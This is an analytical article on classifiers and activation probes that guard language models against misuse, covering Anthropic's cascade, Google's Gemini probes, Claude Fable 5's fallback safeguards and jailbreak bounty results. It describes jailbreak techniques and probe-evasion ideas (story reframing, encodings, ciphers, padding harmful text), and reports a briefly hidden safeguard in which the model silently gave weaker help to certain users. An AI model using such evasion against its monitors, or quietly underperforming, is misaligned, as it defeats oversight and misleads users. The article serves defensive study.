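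The published compute figures are consistent. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 64 units of compute on the scale used above, running it on 5.5% of traffic takes about 3.5, which matches the published figure. The probe adds almost nothing. The claim that the probe and classifier together could match the classifier's robustness with a hundredth of its compute applies only to the fixed test set. In production, where 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the saving is about 18-fold.

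Anthropic says the newer system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic, down from 23.7%, but the two percentages refer to different protected models. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage when the protected model uses more compute. If the model used a fifth as much, the 1% would become about 5%. The drop from 100 to 3.5 is a fairer comparison and a larger reduction, at nearly 29-fold. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company rolled out the newer system in the first half of 2026 and tuned the filters on Claude Fable 5 much more strictly.

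### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham and colleagues describe the final system as the most robust of the four. The table gives their counts, with 95% intervals calculated from them:

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% |
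| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% |
| Cascade without probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random at a steady rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is μ, then:

**Probability of finding k vulnerabilities = e^(−μ) × μ^k ÷ k!**

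For the final system, k is 1. There would be only a 2.5% chance of finding one vulnerability or none if μ were 5.57, and only a 2.5% chance of finding any if μ were 0.025. Dividing these limits by 198,000 attempts gives a range of 0.1 to 28.1 vulnerabilities per million attempts.

This interval contains the first system's rate of 18.7. At that rate, attackers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in the final system, but they found one. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the final one would happen about 15% of the time. The true intervals are probably wider, because attempts are not independent. One person may make thousands of attempts to refine a single idea.

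The evidence for exchange classification itself is a little better. The three systems that use it had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no more secure than the first system, a result this good would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data aren't enough to rank the three systems, but they do support the claim that Anthropic cut the computation by a factor of more than 40 from the exchange classifier without any visible loss of robustness, which is arguably the more useful result.

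Anthropic also changed the rules between the second and third campaigns. It gave participants free access instead of credits, showed them sample questions with the grading criteria, replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Some of these changes should have made attacks easier to find. But free access could lead people to make more attempts, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities per attempt even if the system is no harder to break. The first two systems were tested under the same rules, as were the last two, so comparisons within each pair are more reliable than comparisons between the pairs.

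The paper also cites the time attackers needed. They took 30 hours to find the one vulnerability in the final system, the longest minimum time among the four systems. Because there was only one vulnerability, 30 hours is also the average, which is lower than the 33-hour average for the cascade without the probe.

The bounty programme doesn't include everyone who might attack the system, either. According to a footnote, experts working outside it found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't report whether such experts could break the final version. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how American and British government institutes tested several versions of the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and how the company used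 their findings to strengthen its defences. This evidence is hard to quantify, but determined experts with good access have broken at least one version that did well in the bounty programme.

It is unclear whether the probe helps against such people. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal activations. The 2025 study of low-compute monitors raised the opposite concern. The only published test in which people attacked the probe directly found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which mildly supports Anthropic's argument.

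### Refusals and a weight chosen on the test set

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but most of that drop did not come from the probe or the cascade. Anthropic's later implementation of separate prompt and answer classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is 32%.

The final system also doesn't have the lowest refusal rate of the four. Its rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.036% for the cascade without the probe, a difference of 140 requests in a million. The probe seems to have caused some extra false alarms, which would fit its tendency to flag harmless science. But the traffic also differed. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Sonnet 4.5, and the systems protected different models at different times. The rates are all so low that a small change in what people ask about could account for the gap.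 The extra refusals seem acceptable given the money saved, but "lower cost, higher robustness and fewer refusals" is true only in comparison with the first system.

A smaller problem is that, in the experiment on combining classifiers, the researchers chose each pair's weights to let the fewest attacks through on the test set, then reported the result on the same test set. The results therefore overstate how well every combination works. The overstatement is probably slight, because they tuned only one number on some 7,000 exchanges, and equal weights did almost as well for the probe combined with the larger classifier. A more serious limitation is that people had designed the attacks against earlier classifiers.

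### Traffic that no classifier reads

These figures assume the classifiers are running. During the bounty programme for the early prototype, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

A larger gap came to light in 2026. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, which summarises a company risk report, describes an internal setting that had switched off the biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. The setting had also switched off the logging of the classifiers' alerts, so nobody noticed for eleven months. The gap affected about 50,000 contractors and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search all the exchanges. It flagged 1,197, most of which came from the company's own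 staff or from deliberate tests. A manual review of the other 62 found no clear case of malicious use.

Anthropic has since added a check that doesn't depend on a gate. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each answer to assess the conversation, and replies with a brief report for Anthropic's reviewers. This adds little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, at a false positive rate of 1%.

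These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so harmful conversations that both miss don't lower them. Anthropic says the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that its other safeguards missed, which is better evidence that it widens coverage. The method would make a poor filter, though, because at a false positive rate of 1% it would wrongly stop about 100,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations, 20 times as many as the probe and classifier refuse in total. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, it only marks conversations for later review.

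## Activation probes and Google's use of them in Gemini

Anthropic's probe selects which exchanges go to a larger classifier, so the larger classifier can't correct the probe's misses. A probe takes the protected model's activations as input instead of the text, but activations reflect wording, grammar and length as well as meaning. A probe can come to rely on wording, grammar or length if they predict the labels in its training data.

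### High scores on familiar data

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the activations of the prompt's last token in the model's last layer. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate.

The researchers then trained probes on one collection of harmful prompts plus Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested them on other collections. Recall on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, was between 0% and 43%, and using larger models did not improve it. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B flagged 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 5.4% of the harmless ones in Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. Its harmful training examples were questions, whereas HarmBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions. The probe may have learned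 to treat instructions as safe, the reverse of the pattern Tasawong and colleagues found in WildGuard's training data.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts how often words and short phrases occur in harmful and harmless prompts. Its accuracy on familiar data was 84–100%, and usually above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore almost enough to separate these datasets, though this doesn't prove that the probes rely on it.

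A more direct test kept the form of the harmful prompts and removed the harm. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous part of each prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. It then reworded these cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. These are the results for probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca:

| Model | Accuracy on original data | Cleaned prompts wrongly flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts wrongly flagged |
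|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the datasets, the probes wrongly flagged 63–92% of the cleaned prompts. They also flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which contain alarming words. These probes depended on phrasing and vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, because probes on other layers and a small neural network failed in much the same way. But they trained all of these on the same kind of data, in which harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections. The probes could not learn from this data that a harmless prompt can have the form of a harmful one.

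The protected models did much better than the probes. When the researchers asked three of them whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, even on HarmBench and AdvBench. Wang and colleagues infer that the models understand harm but the probes fail to extract that understanding. This is plausible, but the published comparison leaves out the cleaned prompts, which were the hardest test for the probes.

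### Evidence that probes detect more than wording

Different training data seems to help. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, in which nearly every kind of harmless prompt has a harmful counterpart with the same alarming words. He tested each probe on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's.

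On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They appear to detect something beyond the words, but they still respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos also found that a probe trained on one model usually worked about as well on models developed from it, which could save operators from retraining a probe for every release.

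Another way to use the model's understanding is to ask it to classify the prompt before the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append a short instruction to do this, read the activations at the end of the instruction, and then discard the instruction so that it can't affect the answer. Anthropic had tried adding a similar question in its 2025 study of low-compute monitors. David and Fomin's instruction raised the AUC by up to about 4 points on datasets left out of training. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit doesn't come from mentioning attacks. David and Fomin don't claim that the instruction makes the probe detect harmfulness itself.

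*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) does make that claim for its own probes. Probes trained on harmful texts placed in templates did nearly as well as probes trained on real model messages. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on formatting, but they could still depend on particular words, because the texts in the templates kept their usual vocabulary.

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results for internal detectors. Its detector, SIREN, averages the activations of every layer in a model over the tokens and trains a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights towards zero. It then keeps the activations with the largest weights, gives more influence to layers whose probes did well, and passes the result to a small neural network. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the best single layer was in the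 middle and reached an F1 of about 79. Combining the layers added about 8 points.

The researchers compared SIREN with guard models that developers had built from the same underlying models:

| Underlying model | SIREN, average F1 | Guard model, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 (Qwen3Guard) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.7 | 70.7 (Llama Guard 3) |
| Qwen3 4B | 86.7 | 83.4 (Qwen3Guard) |
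| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 77.0 (Llama Guard 3) |

SIREN had an advantage because it was trained on examples from all seven benchmarks and so could learn how each one labels harm. Even so, both sizes of Qwen3Guard beat it on two of the seven. A fairer test used Think, a collection of models' written reasoning that was not part of SIREN's training data. On Think, SIREN's F1 was on average 11.2% higher than that of guards in the 8-billion-parameter class. This makes it unlikely that SIREN had only memorised its benchmarks, but Jiao and colleagues did not test a word-counting classifier, so it's hard to tell how much of SIREN's performance depends on more than vocabulary.

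The results of such comparisons depend heavily on the benchmark. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports an F1 of 99% for its probes on WildJailbreak but only 83–84% on BeaverTails and Aegis2, all with the same protected model.

Jiao and colleagues estimate that guard models use about four times as much computation as SIREN. They assume that a guard model generates four tokens, but Llama Guard needs only one for its verdict, so the saving could be smaller. If a service runs SIREN on the same model it is protecting, the activations already exist, so SIREN adds very little computation.

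### Combining thousands of token scores

Averaging over tokens works for short texts but can hide a harmful request in a long one. Kramár and colleagues encountered this problem at Google DeepMind when training probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. A user can submit up to about a million tokens, such as several code repositories, with a short request among them. None of the 3,175 training examples were that long.

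A probe of this kind scores each token, and the service must then combine the scores into one verdict. Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, ordinary tokens score −1, and the service flags any prompt whose final score is above 0.

| Final score | Ten consecutive tokens at +5 | One stray token at +5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | −0.994 | −0.9994 |
| Highest single token | +5 | +5 |
| Highest mean of ten consecutive tokens | +5 | −0.4 |

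The mean misses the harmful passage, and the plain maximum wrongly flags a harmless prompt over one odd word. The rolling mean classifies both correctly. Its advantage over the plain maximum grows with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more tokens that could score too high. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the maximum would flag 63% of harmless million-token prompts.

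An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token. If the ten harmful tokens each get 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the weighted average is +2.6 in a 1,000-token prompt, which clearly flags it. The average falls to −0.2 in a 10,000-token prompt and to −0.99 in a million-token prompt. The probe still recognises the harmful tokens just as well, but the longer prompts contain enough ordinary tokens to outweigh them.

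The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further study combines the two ideas by computing an attention-weighted average in every window of ten tokens and taking the highest. They also tried a version that takes the highest-scoring single tokens, and searched for other designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept also rely on maximum scores.

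### What the probes missed

The table shows some of the results. "Ordinary" prompts are everyday coding requests. The last column is a weighted average of all the error rates, including some not shown here.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 6.06% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
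| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to classify | 13.42% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 35.50% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Selected design, but with highest single tokens | 1.73% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 1.85% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 4.76% | 27.61% | 0.1% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 43.39% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
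| Mean linear probe | 99.13% | 47.56% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe with moving average | 1.73% | 14.15% | 1.01% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe, but with highest single tokens | 0.0% | 3.94% | 1.88% | 43.97% | 21.93% |

The mean linear probe missed nearly every attack inside a long input, and the attention probe missed most of them. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long inputs, but their results show too few. The selected probe missed 3.03% of these attacks. Most of the reported miss rates are consistent with a set of 231 attacks, of which the selected probe would have missed 7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 14. The selected probe did much better than the older probes, but the small difference between it and Flash is weak evidence that it is better than Flash.

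The probe in the bottom row caught every long attack and nearly all the narrative ones, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, which would make it useless in practice.

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, and the attention probe trained this way had the lowest weighted error of any probe. However, it cost 22 times as much to train, because the activations for such long texts don't fit into the chips' memory. A company could probably afford that once, but the cost is a bigger obstacle when researchers want to try thousands of designs, as they did with AlphaEvolve.

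The new designs were developed with some information about long inputs. AlphaEvolve's feedback included errors on some long examples, although the probes never trained on them. On open datasets whose test examples resembled the training data, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as the best of the other probes. The new designs therefore seem to help mainly when inputs differ in length from the training data.

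### Relying on a few tokens

A rolling mean protects against a stray word only if the tokens in each window have about equal weight, and in the selected probe they don't. If the stray token in the example has 150 times the weight of its neighbours, its window averages +4.7 instead of −0.4, and the probe raises a false alarm.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in practice, both Google's and Anthropic's designs rely too heavily on a few high-scoring tokens, and so flag experts who use technical terms for harmless reasons. It proposes training a probe on the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, instead of concentrating on the single highest, and penalizing the probe when its scores within a harmless exchange are uneven.

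On their biology tests, this raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes. On chemical weapons, with Llama 3.1 as the protected model, Google's design scored 70.1%, Anthropic's 78.9% and the new one 81.7% on an AUC that gives extra weight to low false positive rates. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and Google had developed its probe for cyberattacks, so the ranking could differ in other evaluations.

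The requirement that eight windows agree is also weaker because the windows overlap. Each token belongs to 16 of them, so one very high score can raise all eight of the highest-scoring windows. He and colleagues acknowledge that long expert conversations full of technical terms still cause false alarms, since a sustained discussion of pathogens can produce high scores in many places, whatever its purpose.

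### How the weights decide the ranking

Google's ranking depends on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. The published results fit this formula, with each rate averaged over the test sets of its type:

**Weighted error = (50 × ordinary false alarm rate + 5 × miss rate + 2 × security false alarm rate) ÷ 57**

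For the selected probe, the three averages are about 0.97%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which gives 2.6%.

There are five sets of attacks and only two of ordinary prompts, so one extra percentage point of false alarms on long ordinary prompts counts as much as 25 points of missed long attacks. Four extra points count as much as missing every long attack.

Weighting the false alarm rate more heavily than the miss rate can make sense because harmful requests are rare. Suppose again that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful. Among 10 million requests, one percentage point of false alarms is about 100,000 harmless prompts, while ten points of misses is 10 attacks. These count equally under the weights, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If attacks were a hundred times more common, the same weights would make each miss count as much as only 100 false alarms.

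Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the probes had few false alarms but missed far too many attacks, and they published both sets of results. They chose the probes' thresholds to minimise the weighted error on separate validation data, so the thresholds also differ between the two sets.

| Classifier | Rank with weight 5 | Rank with weight 1 | Long attacks missed with weight 1 |
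|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1st | 8th | 6.06% |
| Selected probe | 6th | 2nd | 9.96% |
| Attention probe | 9th | 3rd | 92.21% |

With the lower weight, an attention probe that misses 92% of long attacks ranks third, and the selected probe ranks second despite missing 70% of narrative attacks. Flash drops to eighth, even though its verdicts are the same, because its false alarms now count more relative to its misses.

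This may also explain the paper's mistaken claim that one of the probes outperforms all the language models. With the final weights, both Flash and Pro have a lower error than every probe. Two probes do beat all the language models with the original weights, so the claim could be left over from an earlier draft.

### Sending the uncertain cases to Gemini

Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model, so a service can use the probe for clear cases and run the language model only when the probe's score is ambiguous. This is the two-threshold cascade described in the first section.

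To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every prompt to Gemini. They then gradually let the probe decide more prompts itself, clearing those with the lowest scores and flagging those with the highest. At each step, they expand the probe's share at whichever end adds less error per Gemini call saved. The total error can fall at first, because the probe is sometimes right where Gemini is wrong.

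The best combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than either alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost, but that figure probably describes a different setting. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, unless those prompts are unusually short. An appendix gives the share for the best combination as about 3%, which would cost about a thirty-third as much. The saving is large in any case, but its exact size is unclear.

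The size of the cascade's accuracy advantage is also uncertain. Most of the 95% intervals overlap, and Kramár and colleagues advise caution about ranking the methods. They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on the validation data. The intervals for the probes show how much the result would vary if they repeated this process. The intervals don't include the variation due to which attacks happened to be in the test set, which matters when a miss rate depends on 7 attacks.

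In simulated repetitions, the selected probe beat the two older linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time, so there is no real evidence that either is better.

The researchers also used the test results to choose the cascade's setting, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would on new data. They argue that this hardly matters because they varied only one number. More importantly, they report only the cascade's overall error. If the probe confidently clears a narrative attack, the attack never reaches Flash, and the published figures don't show how often this happens.

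### Unreadable text and attackers who adapt

A probe has one advantage over a separate guard model when someone disguises a request, because the probe uses the chat model's own understanding of the text. He et al. tested this with five ciphers that Llama 3.1 could not read at first. The probe's AUC was about 0.60, not much better than chance. After they trained the model to read the ciphers, the same probe reached an AUC of up to 0.99 without being retrained. The probe's weakness on ciphers the model can't read matters less, because the model can't do much to help with those requests.

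Reworded requests are harder to detect. For the narrative attacks in Google's table, Gemini 2.5 Pro recast each harmful request as part of a story. An automatic grader checked that the harm survived by comparing Gemini's answer with the answer a version without safety training had given to the original request. The selected probe missed 183 of 431 of these attacks (42.46%), while the same design using the highest single-token scores missed 22.97%. Kramár and colleagues still preferred the selected probe because its overall results were less uncertain.

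The researchers call this test adaptive, but in its final version the attacking model made only one attempt at each request and got no feedback from the probe. In an earlier version, the model had ten turns and learned after each one whether it had succeeded. This worked no better than ten separate first attempts, so the researchers dropped it. The model was probably bad at learning from feedback, and a determined person might be better at it.

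Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even without feedback. The best automated attacker succeeded on 26% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, but a service that only blocks individual prompts doesn't limit how many times people can try.

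He and colleagues tested their probe only against fixed attacks, and warn that someone who knew about it could evade it by adding harmless text or spreading out the signs of harm. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that doing so may be impossible. Google has used their findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, but their paper includes no refusal rates or attack results for the deployed version.

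## Claude Fable 5 and the price of a wide safety margin

When Google ranked its probes, it weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Anthropic made the opposite trade-off with Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers deliberately set to flag many harmless requests.

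### Which requests went to a weaker model

At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

The biology classifier was especially broad. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but the company was no longer sure this was enough, so it diverted most requests about biology or chemistry. The day after the release, a writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

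A fourth safeguard was initially hidden from users. If a request seemed aimed at developing a rival language model, Fable 5 would still handle it itself but give less effective help (system card, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of angry reactions from AI researchers, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

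Hiding a flag has the advantage that people looking for a wording that passes get no feedback. But harmless users can't complain about false alarms either, because they only see a worse answer. The company therefore loses one of its main ways of learning that a classifier is reacting to the wrong thing.

Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false positive rate. If a typical session had 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of being flagged, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. That is roughly five times the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's probe and classifier would have refused in the shadow test on Sonnet 4.5. The true ratio could be quite different, because flags probably cluster in the sessions of people who work in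 biology or security.

### Why a wide margin depends less on wording

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid a flag, and that the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier scores each request by its log-odds of harm. Scores for harmless coding requests follow a bell curve with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. A plainly worded request for attack code scores +4.

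| Threshold for flagging | Harmless coding requests flagged | Drop in score needed to get the attack request through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | More than 4 points |
| −3 | 6.7% | More than 7 points |

With the lower threshold, the classifier still catches an attacker who finds a wording that takes 5 points off the score. It is just as sensitive to wording as before and no better at recognising meaning, but more of the reworded versions still score above the threshold. False alarms also become about 50 times as common.

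The margin works only against changes that lower the score moderately, and a disguise that the classifier can't read at all could lower it by any amount.

The widest safety margin covers a whole topic. At launch, Fable 5's biology classifier covered nearly all of biology, so it behaved much like OpenAI's topic gate, except that a flag switched which model answered, while OpenAI's gate sends the text for a closer check. Both depend less on wording, but the topic itself becomes the trigger, which is how a harmless question about protein gets flagged.

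### What an error costs when a weaker model answers

The right threshold for a classifier depends on what happens to the harmless requests it flags. The user gets nothing if the classifier refuses the request, but loses only the difference between Claude Fable 5's answer and Opus 4.8's if it passes the request to Opus 4.8.

Flagging a request makes sense when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected loss to harmless users. If the probability of harm is p, that means p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm, or:

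**Odds of harm > cost of a false alarm ÷ harm prevented by a correct flag**

Suppose an answer from Fable 5 is worth 10 units to a harmless user and an answer from Opus 4.8 is worth 8. The user then loses 10 units from a wrong refusal and 2 from a wrong fallback to Opus 4.8. If a correct refusal prevents 10,000 units of harm, the service should refuse when the odds of harm are above 1 to 1,000. Opus 4.8 might give an attacker some help, so a correct fallback prevents slightly less harm, perhaps 9,000 units. The service should then switch models when the odds are above 1 to 4,500, so the safety margin can be considerably wider with fallbacks than with refusals.

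By the same formula, a fallback is pointless if the weaker model can do everything the attacker wants, because switching to it prevents no harm and so every flag is a loss.

Some users also lose more than others. The person who asked about protein lost almost nothing, because Opus 4.8 can surely explain protein well enough. A virologist who needed Fable 5's extra ability lost most of the reason for using it. The silliest false alarms are probably the least harmful, though they attract the most ridicule. A fallback also lets an AI agent continue its task, whereas a single refusal may end it.

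The strict safeguards also had a drawback that false positive rates don't measure. Anthropic required businesses to let it keep all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could look for new attacks and for patterns across many requests. The company admitted that this policy hurt its relations with customers.

### Three weeks offline

Before the release, an external bug bounty programme ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

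Researchers at Amazon found a much narrower attack. They got past the classifiers by rewording a request, and Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

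Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* disputes that the finding justified a recall. When the company later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By the reasoning above, flagging these requests would have prevented little or no harm, because the attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check at least the general claim about other models. Techzine, which is otherwise critical of Anthropic's attempts to write rules for the industry, agreed that the bypass was minor at most, but noted that outsiders knew little about it.

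The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier trained to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging, widening an already wide safety margin. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, and Anthropic hasn't published how often the classifier catches other rewordings or how much false alarms increased. The company also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

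In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can verify users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
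| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

One of these distinctions would be hard for any classifier to make. Finding a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it and low-risk if they could. But the request looks the same in both cases, and nobody knows which vulnerabilities the model will find until it has run. Even a classifier that processes the answer would need information about what other models can do. Much of the margin in cybersecurity may therefore come from the policy and not from how well the classifier interprets language.

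### Whether anyone can block every bypass

Wired reported in June 2026 that the White House was demanding safeguards without any such bypass. The demand has some logic. If a developer relies on safeguards to justify releasing a model that can do exceptional damage, a known way past them weakens that justification, no matter who finds it first.

Anthropic replied that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and argues that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases. It aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to find, and relied on monitoring to catch the rest.

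Researchers who break safeguards professionally mostly agree with the company's factual claims. *State of Jailbreaks* describes the work of Davies and his team with most of the leading developers, including tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. The team found universal jailbreaks in every frontier system it tested, although developers' safety work had made them much harder to find. These results probably predate Fable 5, so they show a pattern but don't prove anything about this model.

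The threshold example suggests why the demand is hard to meet. A service can catch more rewordings by lowering the threshold, but it can be sure of catching them all only if it flags everything. For Fable 5, this would mean that Opus 4.8 answered every request, which is the same as not releasing Fable 5. The government could more reasonably have asked how much effort a bypass takes and how much the attacker gains from it.

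### What FAR.AI's test found

In the week of 13 July, after Fable 5's return, FAR.AI tried to measure the effort by testing four companies' models under the same conditions. The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). These include story framings, false claims of authority, encodings and fixed follow-up questions. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

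The researchers tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen with the help of experts. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
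|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

With expert guidance, 77% of the combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, up from 6.3% with random search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from 1.8% to 46%. The experts succeeded in mostly the same domains as the random search, so even a random search gives a fair picture of where a system is weak.

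A single model's coverage could also differ greatly between domains. Expert guidance produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

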